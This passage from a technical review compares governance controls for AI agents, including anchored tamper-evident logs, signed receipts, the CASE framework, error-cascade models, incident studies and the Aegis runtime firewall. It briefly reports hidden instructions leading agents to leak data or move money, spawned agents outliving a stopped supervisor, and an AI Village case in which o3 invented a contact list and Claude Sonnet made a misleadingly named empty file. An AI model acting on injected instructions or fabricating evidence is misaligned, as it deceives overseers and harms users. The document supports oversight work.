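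When a company owns and runs an agent, an outside auditor still needs the company's help to decrypt the receipts. Figuera suggests encrypting each receipt so that a regulator can decrypt it too, but has not built this.

### An outside party holds the hash

A company can get some independent evidence without asking every service to sign receipts. It can regularly give an outside party a hash of its log, a practice known as anchoring. If someone later rewrites the log, its hash will no longer match the one the outside party holds. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) builds and tests a system that does this.

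Each event in the log has eight fields: the proposed action, the policy check, any human approval, the action that ran, its effects, the sources and environment used, the software versions, and the chain of delegation. The system links each event to the previous one with a hash and groups the events into batches, usually of 100. Within a batch, it combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash remains. This last hash is the root of a structure called a Merkle tree. To prove that an event belongs to a batch of 100, the company needs only about seven other hashes.

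The system links each batch to the one before it:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Mₜ is the root for batch t, H is the hash function, and Rₜ is the 32-byte value that the company anchors. A verifier recomputes the path from the event to Rₜ, compares the result with the anchored value, and checks the link to the previous batch. If the company also provides the key to the encrypted event, the verifier can decrypt the contents and check their hash.

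The choice of outside party determines whom the verifier has to trust:

| Method | What the verifier relies on | Who can verify |
|---|---|---|
| No anchor | The company running the agent | That company |
| Signed summary of the log | The holder of the signing key | Anyone with the public key |
| Transparency log | The log's operator | Anyone with the proof |
| Timestamping authority | The authority | Anyone with its certificate |
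| Public blockchain | The blockchain remaining available | Anyone with the proof |

Bindschaedler and colleagues chose a public blockchain because organizations in a dispute may not have agreed on a neutral party beforehand. They accept that a timestamping authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for organizations that have agreed on one. Most companies buying or selling an agent already sign a contract, so they could name a neutral party in it and avoid the blockchain.

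In the tests, a hash chain alone detected 90% of edits and deletions, missing only those to the final event. Adding the Merkle tree raised this to 100%. But neither detected a second version of the log whose hashes were all consistent, such as a copy rewritten by an administrator. Comparing that version with the anchored values exposed it in all ten tests.

Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost an estimated $2.30 on a network built on Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The workloads were mostly synthetic, and the researchers did not test the other kinds of anchor.

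Anchoring does not protect events logged after the latest anchor. Zhou tested this with a log of 600 entries and an outside copy of the hash at entry 400. Cutting the log to 350 entries was detectable, but cutting it to 550 was not. More frequent anchors leave fewer events unprotected, but only if the anchors reach the outside party and someone checks them.

An anchor proves that a record existed in a certain form by a certain time. Brömme points out that a compromised logging system could replace a real message with a harmless one before anchoring it. The hash would then protect the substitute. Zhao proves that protecting the recorded entries also doesn't ensure that every event was recorded.

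### Keys, privacy and cooperation

Companies that keep verifiable evidence must look after their cryptographic keys for as long as anyone may need to check the records. This includes replacing keys, revoking stolen ones, and keeping old public keys available to verifiers. In Sello, an owner who loses the private key can never read past receipts. Splitting a signing key between several holders reduces the risk from a single theft, but Brömme warns that this helps little if all the holders work within the same compromised environment.

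Detailed records also contain sensitive information. The Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and read nothing else. However, each event key is derived from a batch key, and a court that obtained the batch key could read every event in the batch. Sello encrypts the details of an action but leaves the service's key identifier visible in the log. Anyone with the agent's token can also find its receipts.

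Figuera notes that the EU AI Act requires companies using high-risk systems to keep logs for six months, while privacy law may require them to delete personal data. Destroying a record's encryption key makes the record unreadable without breaking the hash chain. In the Agent Flight Recorder, deleting an event's key is not enough, because anyone with the batch key can recompute it. The batch key is derived from a master secret, so a company would also have to make sure that nobody could use that secret to restore the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that such deletion satisfies European privacy law. Deletion also removes evidence, because without the record's contents the anchored hash proves only that some record existed.

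Brömme suggests anchoring events according to their risk. A company could anchor approvals, data transfers and policy exceptions immediately, and routine messages in periodic batches. This limits cost and exposure, but someone has to decide in advance which events may matter in a dispute.

The largest obstacle to receipts signed by the receiving service is getting services to cooperate. Figuera reports that no services had adopted Sello as of May 2026 and that they had no reason to. Regulation could require receipts, payment systems could make them a condition of settlement, or customers could pay more for services that issue them. A large company could also require receipts in its supplier contracts, but it has no such leverage over a stranger who receives an email from its agent.

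## The case for controls at every scale, from one agent to a fleet

Signed receipts can prove that each agent followed its rules, but the agents may still cause damage together. One agent can pass on a mistaken fact, and the next can act on it without exceeding its permissions. Telukunta and colleagues designed the CASE (Control, Adaptive, Supervisory and Engineering) framework, published in August 2026, for both these failures and those of single agents. Each of its four layers has controls from a different discipline.

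| Layer | Discipline | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Control theory, which keeps a machine near a target by measuring and correcting it | The agent drifts from its task or keeps repeating a failed step |
| Interacting agents | Complex adaptive systems, the study of how group behaviour arises from interactions | An error spreads from agent to agent |
| People supervising agents | Supervisory cybernetics, the study of how much a controller can handle | Supervisors receive more decisions than they can judge |
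| The whole fleet | Engineering operations, the methods for running large online services | Quality falls unnoticed, or nobody can reverse a bad release |

Most companies release agents using the same methods they use for ordinary software. Telukunta and colleagues object that approving agents one at a time reveals little about how two hundred of them will behave once they share memory and tools.

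The paper lists 36 kinds of control, each with the theory behind it and the failure it prevents. A company could build any of them without studying the theory, so the four disciplines are useful in practice mainly for pointing out failures the company might overlook. CASE assumes the company already has ordinary security, such as authentication and patching.

### One agent: spending caps and a fallback

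Control theory treats an agent much like a heating system. The task sets the target, logs and evaluations measure how far the agent has drifted from it, and guardrails correct the agent. The company must be able to detect drift and bring the agent back to a safe state.

A budget cap limits the money, time or model usage an agent can spend on a task. CASE places the cap in the gateway, not in the prompt. For the procurement agent described earlier, the gateway could refuse further model calls after EUR 3 or 20 minutes. The evidence is the gateway's own record of the running total and the refused call.

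A fallback rule deals with repeated failure. Suppose a vendor's system keeps rejecting an order because some fields are wrong. If the number of wrong fields has not fallen after three attempts, the gateway stops the agent and passes the task to a person or a simpler fixed procedure. The log should record each attempt, the number of wrong fields and the handover.

Telukunta and colleagues also recommend removing old failed attempts from the text the model receives, because they can lead the agent to keep retrying. The company should still keep those attempts in the log for auditors.

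### Interacting agents: declared connections and isolation cells

Testing every agent separately leaves out the risk that comes from their interactions. CASE writes the total risk of a group as

R = Σ Rᵢ + Σ φ(i, j) + higher-order terms

Rᵢ is the risk from agent i alone, and φ(i, j) is the extra risk from the effect of one agent on another. The higher-order terms cover effects that need three or more agents. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each agent has an expected loss of EUR 1,000 a month and each one-way connection adds EUR 50. Ignoring the higher-order terms gives these totals:

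| Arrangement | Agents alone | Connections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, all connected | EUR 10,000 | 90 × 50 = EUR 4,500 | EUR 14,500 |
| 20 agents, all connected | EUR 20,000 | 380 × 50 = EUR 19,000 | EUR 39,000 |
| 20 agents in four separate groups of five | EUR 20,000 | 80 × 50 = EUR 4,000 | EUR 24,000 |

Doubling the number of agents nearly triples the risk if they are all connected, but dividing them into groups removes most of the increase.

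To control these connections, a company first needs a registry of them. Each team declares which agents its own agent exchanges messages with and which memory stores it reads or changes. The release software compares the declaration with the agent's settings and blocks deployment if it finds an undeclared connection. The registry and the comparison results are the audit evidence. Agents can also affect each other through channels that nobody thought to declare, such as a shared mailbox, so the company should also compare the registry with actual traffic.

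The separate groups, called isolation cells, each have their own budget and limits on the requests they can send. A circuit breaker cuts traffic to other cells when errors rise above a threshold. An auditor can check the breaker's settings, why it was placed where it is, and the record of each time it cut traffic.

A company that isolates its agents from one another still needs to check their work where it is combined. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 configurations of models and agents on six benchmarks. Errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently, without exchanging messages, and the system combined their results unchecked. They grew only 4.4-fold when a central coordinator checked the results first.

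### How far one error spreads

CASE measures the spread of errors with k, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. The design target is a k below 1, even under the heaviest load. In a simple branching model, one error causes k others, those cause k² more, and so on. The expected total, including the first error, is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

If the number of further errors follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of random events, the model also gives the variation around that average:

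| k | Expected number of errors | Standard deviation | Errors that cause no others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 41% |

At k = 0.8, almost half of all errors stop immediately, but a few cause very long cascades. A company that looks only at typical cases could miss the long ones, so Telukunta and colleagues recommend monitoring the distribution of cascade sizes. When k is 1 or more, the sum is infinite, and an error may spread until it reaches every connected agent or someone stops it.

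The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much a check between agents would help. If k is 0.8, a check that catches three of every eight errors passed on would reduce k to 0.5 and the expected cascade from five errors to two.

This model assumes that every error is equally likely to spread and that there are always more agents to affect. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) notes that a branching model of power failures leaves out the mechanisms by which they spread, so engineers must validate it before using it for predictions.

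### Supervisors: kill-switch drills and direct alerts

A kill switch lets an authorized person stop an agent, a cell or the whole fleet. Dave Chatterjee warns in his INFORMS column *The Agentic Governance Gap* (2026) that many such switches are documented but nobody has tested them under realistic conditions. CASE calls for companies to hold a drill every quarter and record how long each step takes.

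In a drill, staff could start a test agent that places dummy orders, then simulate a fault. The record would show when the fault began, when someone noticed it, who used the switch, and when the last order went out. If the agent places 20 orders a minute and takes four minutes to stop, a real fault would produce 80 more orders after someone decided to stop it.

The drill should include any agents that the test agent has started. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that such agents can keep running after their supervising agent stops. It recommends passing the shutdown signal to them and giving every agent a limited lifetime in case the signal fails.

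Another control at this layer sends the most serious alerts directly to an accountable executive, because warnings can lose urgency as they pass through several levels of staff. The evidence is the rule that triggers the alert and the time the executive received it. CASE also sets a condition for whether supervisors have enough capacity to oversee their agents.

### The fleet: releases, rollback and error budgets

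Once a company runs hundreds of agents, it can't rely on each team to remember every control. CASE therefore requires every agent to pass through the same release gate before production. Software at the gate confirms that the agent's evaluations cover its task, that the registry lists its connections, and that it has only the tools it needs. The result of each check is stored with the agent's version number and serves as audit evidence.

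The company should release code, prompts and policies as one package and roll them back together. Suppose a new version of the procurement agent has a prompt with instructions to use a new payment tool and a policy that permits this. If staff roll back only the policy, the agent will keep trying to use a tool it no longer has permission for. Trying each release on a small group of agents first limits the damage, but rolling it back does not cancel orders those agents have already placed.

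CASE also adapts the error budget, which engineers use to decide when an online service is too unreliable to keep changing. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a Google example in which 99.9% of requests must succeed, so a service that receives a million requests in four weeks is allowed 1,000 errors. If the service exceeds that number, the team halts all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service meets its target again.

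For agents, CASE counts wrong decisions as well as technical failures. These include invented facts that lead to actions, breaches of policy and excessive costs. The budget is

B = (1 − target) × number of decisions

If the procurement agent makes 20,000 decisions a month and the target is 99.5%, the budget is 0.005 × 20,000 = 100 errors. CASE then links the agent's autonomy, a, to the remaining budget:

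a(t) = g(B_remaining(t))

The function g must never give the agent more autonomy when less of the budget remains. The company chooses the levels, which could look like this:

| Errors this month | Budget left | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 51–100 | Place orders up to EUR 5,000 without approval |
| 50–79 | 21–50 | Place orders up to EUR 1,000 without approval |
| 80–99 | 1–20 | Draft orders for a person to place |
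| 100 or more | 0 | Draft orders only; the company grants no new permissions |

Under this arrangement, the agent's recent record determines its authority, so a manager doesn't have to notice the problem and intervene. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit (2026) already includes the basic parts, such as error budgets and circuit breakers, and Microsoft's *Agent SRE Governance* specifies how they should work for agents.

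However, a simple count gives a EUR 50,000 order to the wrong vendor the same weight as a small order with the wrong department code, so the company should weight errors by severity or keep separate budgets. It also moves work to people just when the agent is performing badly. If a tenth of the 20,000 decisions begin to need approval, reviewers receive 2,000 more requests a month.

### A false alarm in shared memory

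Telukunta and colleagues use a hypothetical scenario to explain how the layers affect each other. It combines kinds of failure that real reports describe separately.

A company runs thousands of agents that sort IT tickets, repair faults and manage accounts. One of them misinterprets a harmless login anomaly:

| Event | Control that could stop the spread |
|---|---|
| A ticket-sorting agent classifies the anomaly as stolen credentials | A monitor that requests more review when the classification is uncertain |
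| The agent writes its conclusion to a memory store, and other agents treat it as fact | Labels that show where each entry came from |
| Repair agents lock accounts and isolate devices, and thousands of tickets reach staff | A direct alert to an executive when lockouts rise sharply |
| Wrong actions use up the error budget, although each agent's dashboard looks normal | An automatic reduction in the agents' autonomy |

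Each ticket looks plausible to the person who reads it, so staff may investigate thousands of separate problems before anyone finds the original mistake.

Some of these controls need more than the table suggests. A label changes nothing unless software acts on it, for example by refusing to lock an account based on one agent's unconfirmed conclusion. The error budget helps only if the company quickly recognizes the lockouts as errors. A monthly count would be too slow, but the company could reduce the agents' autonomy as soon as staff reverse 20 lockouts within an hour.

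*Risks and Controls* describes a case in which false information spread from one agent to others. In mid-2025, four agents in the AI Village, a public experiment, were organizing an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it held the contacts. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list.

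The incident mostly wasted time, and the AI Village is an experiment, not a company. It still casts doubt on CASE's recommendation to use different underlying models for critical work so that agents don't all make the same mistake. The group included models from different companies, and the false belief spread anyway. A label showing that Claude Sonnet had created the file without a source would have addressed the problem more directly.

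Laboratory tests also suggest that shared information deserves particular attention. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that introduced errors into six arrangements of agents answering questions. When every agent that used the shared input received the error, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points.

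### Why easier deployment strains oversight

A release gate makes deploying agents safer but also faster. If teams no longer wait for manual approval, they can add agents as quickly as they find uses for them. The better a company becomes at deploying agents, the sooner its agents do more than its supervisors can follow, which Telukunta and colleagues call the "zero-touch deployment paradox."

The number of possible connections between agents grows faster than the number of agents. A fleet of 50 has 2,450 possible one-way connections and a fleet of 100 has 9,900, but the number of supervisors may be the same for both.

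This is the worst case, and the company can influence it. If the registry limits each agent to four outgoing connections, doubling the fleet from 50 to 100 agents only doubles the connections, from 200 to 400. Controls on interaction therefore also reduce supervisors' workload, though 100 agents still produce more decisions than 50.

Telukunta and colleagues report experiencing this strain on platforms they have operated. After they removed the delay in releasing agents, growth depended on how quickly they could improve oversight. They give no figures for the size of this effect. They advise funding deployment and oversight together, and blocking new agents when a team lacks the capacity to supervise them. The release gate could enforce this by checking that the team responsible for a new agent has the capacity to supervise it.

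### Which formulas a company can measure

The equation for total risk is mainly useful for thinking about the problem. A fleet of 100 agents would need 9,900 estimates of φ, before counting effects that involve three or more agents. Telukunta and colleagues acknowledge that these terms are hard to estimate precisely. The equation still gives a company a good reason to test agents together, even if nobody calculates R.

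The error budget is much easier to use, because the company knows how many decisions its agents made and can check a sample. But a sample can be imprecise. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 of the 20,000 purchasing decisions and find five errors. The best estimate is 100 errors in total, which equals the budget, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30 to 230. The company would need a larger sample to determine with confidence whether the agent had exceeded its budget.

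The spread of errors, k, is harder to measure than the budget, but engineers have estimated the same quantity for power lines. In *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (2017), Dobson, Carrington and colleagues analysed 10,942 automatic outages at a North American utility over 14 years. They grouped outages less than an hour apart into one cascade, and within a cascade they counted a new generation after each gap of more than a minute. Dividing the number of outages after the first generation by the total gave k = 0.28.

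A company could do the same with its agents' errors. If 300 of 1,000 recorded errors followed from earlier ones, k would be 0.3. The company would have to count errors that caused no others, since leaving them out would make the estimate of k too high.

The power-line study also shows two problems with such an estimate. First, an average can hide dangerous conditions. In that study, k was 0.13 in cascades unrelated to weather and 0.55 in those related to it. Second, failures that happen close together may not have caused one another, since a storm may damage several lines independently. Similarly, a faulty model update could make a hundred agents fail at once without any of them passing on an error. Labels that record where each agent got its information would help distinguish such failures from errors that spread between agents.

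Tests with planted errors avoid some of this confusion. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, gave groups of agents a false statement and tracked which agents adopted it. They then estimated the chance that an agent adopts the statement from another agent's output (β) and the chance that it later recovers (δ). In their model, an error initially grows if

β × ρ > δ

where ρ depends on the pattern of connections and equals 3 if every agent reads the output of three others. For a decentralized group, the researchers estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. With three sources per agent, the left side would be 1.11, far above 0.025. Across the four arrangements they fitted, between 82% and 100% of agents had adopted the statement by the end.

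The agents in these tests almost never corrected the error themselves, so a company that wants k below 1 will probably need checks from outside the group. The exact values may not apply to its agents, which have different tasks and tools.

Yu and colleagues found that measurements of individual agents predicted fairly well which arrangements errors would affect most, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.85, but predicted the size of the effect less accurately. A company could therefore plant errors in a test copy of its fleet to decide which connections to protect first, but it should be cautious about using the result to certify that k is below 1 in operation.

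## Which failures each framework covers

A company that checks every action before it runs may see no need for separate controls on groups of agents, because a group acts only through its members. If a mistaken belief spreads among agents and leads one of them to try to lock an account, a runtime check could stop that agent. Tallam's threat model for the Five-Plane architecture already includes malicious agents inside a workflow, and the architecture limits each one to the authority its delegation chain gives it. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) also focuses on individual agents. Its framework records an agent's lifecycle from initiation to termination and relaxes human oversight in stages as the agent proves reliable.

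Telukunta and colleagues object that harmful actions may not break any rule the runtime check enforces. In their false-alarm scenario, the repair agents had permission to lock accounts, and every lockout was a sensible response to the information in shared memory. The disagreement depends on how often agents cause harm together while each stays within its authority. The CASE paper includes three studies of public evidence relevant to this question, on incidents, tools and deployments.

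### What went wrong in 62 incidents

For the incident study, researchers screened 363 candidate accounts and kept 62 that explained how the failure happened and involved a system that planned and used tools on its own. Thirty-five came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, 26 from vendors' post-mortems and security researchers' disclosures, and one from MIT's AI Risk Repository. They excluded robots, vehicles, and attacks tried only on benchmarks.

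Each incident's primary layer was the earliest one whose controls would have interrupted the failure if they had worked. Any other layer that contributed was secondary.

| Layer | Primary | Secondary | Incidents involving the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 52 | 1 | 53 (85%) |
| Interacting agents | 7 | 10 | 17 (27%) |
| People supervising agents | 2 | 41 | 43 (69%) |
| The whole fleet | 1 | 48 | 49 (79%) |

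In a typical single-agent incident, a hidden instruction led an agent to leak data or transfer money. In one kind of interaction failure, an agent passed such an instruction to another.

Telukunta and colleagues predicted that interactions or supervision would be the primary layer in a material share of incidents. Only nine incidents fit that description, and the paper reports the prediction as unsupported and now bases its argument on the secondary layers. Fifty-one incidents (82%) involved more than one layer. Of the 52 single-agent failures, 36 also involved weak supervision and 43 involved weak fleet operations. A company that improved only its single-agent controls would leave those other weaknesses in place.

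### Tools and deployments

The second study examined the public documentation of 22 products: six guardrails and gateways, nine monitoring platforms, and seven systems for running agents or involving people in their decisions. It rated each product's coverage of each layer as full, partial or none. Half the products fully covered single agents, 36% fully covered supervision, and 41% fully covered fleet operations. None fully covered interactions, and only three partially covered them.

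The "Full" label is generous, because a product received it for a layer if its documentation described at least one of that layer's controls in operational detail. A gateway with a spending cap could qualify for the single-agent layer without offering the other eight controls on the CASE list. No product received the label for interactions, even though one well-documented control would have been enough.

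The third study used case studies, engineering blogs, talks and job advertisements to score each layer of 35 companies' deployments from 0 to 1. A score of 0.25 requires evidence that at least some agents in production have a quarter of the layer's listed controls, which means two of eight for interactions. Twenty-eight deployments scored 0.25 for single agents, supervision and fleet operations, and 0 for interactions.

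CASE combines the four scores into one maturity score:

M = 0.6 × m_min + 0.4 × m̄

Here m_min is the lowest of the four scores and m̄ is their average. For the typical deployment:

m̄ = (0.25 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.1875

M = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.1875 = 0.075

This matches the median in the paper. All 35 deployments scored between 0 and 0.125, and the lowest maturity band covers everything below 0.25.

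Telukunta and colleagues weight the weakest layer heavily so that strength elsewhere cannot hide a missing layer. The typical deployment would be in the lowest band even without this weighting, since its plain average is below 0.25. The best deployment scores 0.125 with the weighting, but its plain average of 0.3125 would put it in the next band. Telukunta and colleagues state that their conclusions hold whatever the weight. The ranking of the deployments does hold, but with a weight of 0.2 or less on the weakest layer, the best deployment would move out of the lowest band.

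The weight also determines which investment looks best. Raising the typical deployment's interaction score from 0 to 0.25 would lift its total from 0.075 to 0.25, enough to reach the next band. Raising its single-agent score by the same amount would lift the total only to 0.1. This difference follows from the formula Telukunta and colleagues chose. They present it as a rule for allocating money, but it doesn't show that interaction controls would prevent more harm.

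### How much the three studies can support

All three studies use the authors' own list of controls as the standard of comparison. The single-agent part of the list includes controls most companies would have anyway, such as spending caps and narrow tool permissions. The interaction part includes more specialized work, such as simulating the whole population of agents or monitoring the distribution of cascade sizes, but it omits some controls that limit interactions. For example, Tallam's rule that authority can only shrink along a delegation chain restrains a rogue agent in a group, but it has no entry of its own on the list and would probably count as a narrow tool permission for a single agent.

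Language models did most of the classification in the incident study. Claude Opus 4.8 read each account under two differently worded sets of instructions and extracted features of the failure, and fixed rules converted those features into layers. GPT-5.6-terra, a model from another provider, repeated the work. Telukunta settled the disagreements. Those between the two providers' models led to a net addition of 12 incidents to the original 50.

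The providers' models agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.643, a respectable result on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. However, this figure covers all 363 accounts, including about 300 that the study excluded, and most of the disagreements were over whether an account belonged in the study.

The models agreed much less about secondary layers, on which the 82% figure depends. The paper reports an average Jaccard overlap (the number of layers both models named divided by the number either named) of 0.173. Most incidents may still have involved several layers, since the models could have named different ones, but the counts for particular layers are unreliable. For example, 10 of the 17 incidents counted as involving interactions are included only because of a secondary code.

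The tool study is also incomplete because its 22 products do not include two from Microsoft. The Agent Governance Toolkit, which checks messages between agents, came out four months before the CASE paper. Agent 365, a commercial product that Microsoft (2026) describes as governing "agents and their interactions", became generally available in May. Either product might have earned only partial coverage, because checking messages is much less than measuring how errors spread. But without them, the study can't establish that nobody sells interaction controls.

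Telukunta and colleagues treated a capability as missing from a deployment if it was not disclosed, but few companies have a reason to publish a registry of connections between their agents. The researchers argue that secrecy is unlikely to explain a zero in all 35 cases, because the tools for controlling interactions don't yet exist. However, companies can build their own. The paper's reference architecture includes such a registry and draws on platforms the researchers had operated. If those platforms also had a registry, interaction controls were in use that the public record does not show.

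The zero may also arise because some deployments have only one agent. Telukunta and colleagues say that all 35 run "multi-agent or tool-using systems", which could include a single agent with a few tools. Such an agent scores 0 for interactions even though it has no other agents to interact with. They accept that few companies yet run large groups of agents, which would explain the lack of both products and practice, but they regard the incidents involving interactions as separate evidence of a present risk.

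The paper acknowledges several of these limits. It notes that public databases record spectacular failures more often than silent ones, and it presents the studies as "validation of structure, not precise measurement of magnitude". The software and the models' raw responses have been published, so others can repeat the analysis.

### Why the same incidents favour single-agent controls

By the incident study's rule, a properly working control on one agent would have interrupted 52 of the 62 failures. A company with a limited budget could therefore reasonably start with single-agent controls, especially if it has few agents and they share no memory. Much of what Tallam and Microsoft propose consists of such controls.

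Telukunta and colleagues warn that their rule favours the single-agent layer when classifying incidents. If a narrower permission and an attentive supervisor could each have stopped a payment, the incident counts as a single-agent failure. The 84% can therefore include failures that other controls could also have stopped. The figure is still useful to a company choosing what to build first, because the company needs to know whether a control would have been enough, even if another would have worked too.

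The rule assumes that controls work perfectly, but real controls miss some failures. If single-agent controls stopped 90% of those 52 failures, about five would remain. That is fewer than the seven that began with interactions, so interaction controls would be the natural next investment if costs and damage were similar. If single-agent controls stopped only 70%, about 16 would remain, and improving those controls would still come first.

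Seven incidents are also too few for a precise estimate. Given sampling error alone, the true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 22%, and it could rise as companies connect more agents. The record contains 37 incidents from 2025 and 11 from the first seven months of 2026, about half the 2025 monthly rate, although Telukunta and colleagues describe the incidents as accelerating. Late reporting may account for the drop, so the record doesn't yet show whether incidents are becoming more common.

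### Five proposals compared on scope

The five proposals differ in which agents and actions they cover and in what they leave to other controls.

| Proposal | Unit governed | Stage of use | Unregistered agents | Stated exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 with the AI Controls Matrix | AIUC-1: the agent systems a company submits. Matrix: its AI systems, with duties by role | AIUC-1: certification and regular retests. Matrix: preparation to retirement | Outside the AIUC-1 certificate; the matrix starts by identifying AI systems | AIUC-1 leaves general IT security to ISO 27001 and SOC 2 |
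| Five-Plane architecture | Each action and its delegation chain | Operation, from the plan to the audit record | Covered only if their software lets the policy engine intervene | Model accuracy and alignment, hardware integrity, side-channel attacks, denial of service |
| Agent Governance Toolkit | Tool calls, access to resources, messages between agents | Mainly operation | A scanner looks for them and scores their risk | Reasoning, sequences of allowed actions, outcomes, retrieved knowledge, physical agents |
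| Signed-receipt designs | One decision or action, or a whole run | During and after the action | No receipt unless the action reaches a signer | Vary; Sello leaves the problem of withheld receipts to later versions |
| CASE | Single agents, groups, supervisors and fleets | Release and operation | The release gate keeps them off the company's platform | Ordinary security, which it assumes is in place |

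AIUC-1 and the AI Controls Matrix share a place in the table but overlap only partly. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) compares the matrix's 247 control objectives with the second-quarter 2026 edition of AIUC-1. AIUC-1 fully covers 70 of them, partly covers 73 and does not cover 104. It deliberately leaves 97 of those 104, including objectives on physical security, staff and business continuity, to other standards. The other seven, such as testing the response to an AI incident, concern AI more directly.

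An AIUC-1 certificate covers only the agents a company submits for assessment. The first step of an assessment is to choose which agent systems to include, usually those with the highest risk (Sigman, 2026, *What is AIUC-1?*). That is a reasonable way to spend an audit budget, but a low-risk agent outside the assessment could still feed false information to a certified one.

Microsoft's toolkit governs messages between agents but does not track information passed from one permitted action to the next, according to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*. Its policy engine can intercept actions only from agents that developers have connected to it, although Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* describes the engine as intercepting every action.

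Receipts can cover refused actions as well as completed ones. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for evaluating one agent before and during deployment, asks for a receipt for each proposed action. The receipt records the agent's identity and authority, the policy, the evidence, the tool, the outcome and the time. An evaluator can then replay the action with a change, such as an added approval, and confirm that the system now allows it. CAGE-1 requires the receipt to include a hash or a replay identifier, but not a signature, so an outsider may still have to trust the company that wrote the receipt.

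### Agents nobody registered

A company can't apply a framework's controls to an agent it doesn't know about. TechIntelPro's *Cloud Security Alliance survey* reports that 82% of enterprises had unknown agents, based on 418 responses from IT and security staff in January 2026. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, commissioned the survey. The result shows that many companies lack a full inventory of their agents, but it doesn't show how many unknown agents they have or what those agents can do.

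The toolkit's discovery package, described in Microsoft's *Tutorial 29 — Agent Discovery*, scans running processes, configuration files and GitHub repositories. It merges duplicate findings, compares the results with the company's registry and gives each unregistered agent a risk score. An agent gets 30 points for having no cryptographic identity, 20 for having no owner and 20 for being unregistered. An agent with all three problems that also uses a framework on Microsoft's high-risk list gets another 15, for a total of 85, which is above the critical threshold of 75.

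The score measures how poorly the company governs the agent, not how much damage the agent could do. An agent that can issue payments gets the same score as one that can only read the canteen menu, if both use the same framework and lack the same safeguards. The process scanner looks for command-line patterns from 11 known frameworks, so it could miss a script that an employee wrote from scratch. A company should combine the scan with a review of which accounts can reach its payment, email and customer systems.

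CASE prevents unregistered agents from entering production through the company's platform. This works well for agents that need the platform's credentials or tools. It doesn't stop an employee from running an agent on a laptop with their own password, so a company needs both a release gate and a way to find agents that bypass it.

### What independent incident data would settle

People with no stake in CASE could classify the same 62 incidents without seeing the existing answers. For each layer, they would judge whether a weakness there contributed to the harm and whether a working control there would have been enough to prevent it. The present data identify a sufficient control only at the earliest layer. If the new reviewers found that better supervision would also have stopped 40 of the 52 single-agent failures, a company could choose between supervision and the earlier control based on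 cost and reliability.

The coders should also record whether each harmful action exceeded the agent's authority, how many agents took part and whether they shared memory. If nearly every harmful action broke a rule that software could have checked, Tallam's focus on individual actions would cover most known failures. If every agent stayed within its authority in many of the incidents, the evidence would support Telukunta and colleagues.

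Incident counts can't show whether connected agents fail more often than single agents, because nobody knows how many deployments of each kind were running. To allow that comparison, companies would have to report failures per thousand tasks for single agents and for groups doing similar work. Laboratory tests could provide some of this data sooner. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight*, the Berkeley framework already asks evaluators to compare the performance of groups of agents with that of individual agents. Neither company reports nor laboratory tests would capture unnoticed failures in live systems, which Telukunta and colleagues expect to be most common in supervision and fleet operations.

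## Whether the checks hold in operation

Telukunta and colleagues classified incidents by the earliest control that could have stopped them, and assumed that the control would work. A runtime check works only if it decides correctly, responds quickly enough for the agent to stay useful, and receives every action. Most published tests measure decisions and speed. Few measure whether any actions bypassed the check, although a single bypass can defeat a check even if all its decisions are correct.

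### Correct decisions

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) tested Aegis, a runtime firewall that checks each tool call in three stages. It first extracts all the text from the call's arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep. It then compares this text with 22 patterns typical of attacks, such as a database command hidden in a search term. Finally, it applies the company's rules and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

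In the test, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks, which the researchers had adapted from published techniques. It wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were database queries that used "or" to combine conditions, a form that also appears in a common attack.

The team that built Aegis also chose the 48 attacks, so they were not a random sample of those an agent will meet. Even if they had been, the true miss rate could be as high as 6%. Yuan and colleagues accept that Aegis may miss new kinds of attack. Nian and colleagues, who include two of the three Aegis researchers, rely on the same figures and say that independent replication would strengthen their case.

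The false alarms matter more than 1.2% suggests, because harmless calls vastly outnumber attacks. For a company whose agents make 100,000 harmless calls a day, the expected number is

0.012 × 100,000 = 1,200 false alarms a day

If the agents also received ten attacks a day and Aegis caught them all, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. Reviewing one day's alarms at two minutes each would take 40 hours. These figures are rough because the sample contained only six false alarms. The true false-alarm rate could be from about 0.44% to 2.6%, or 440 to 2,600 false alarms a day.

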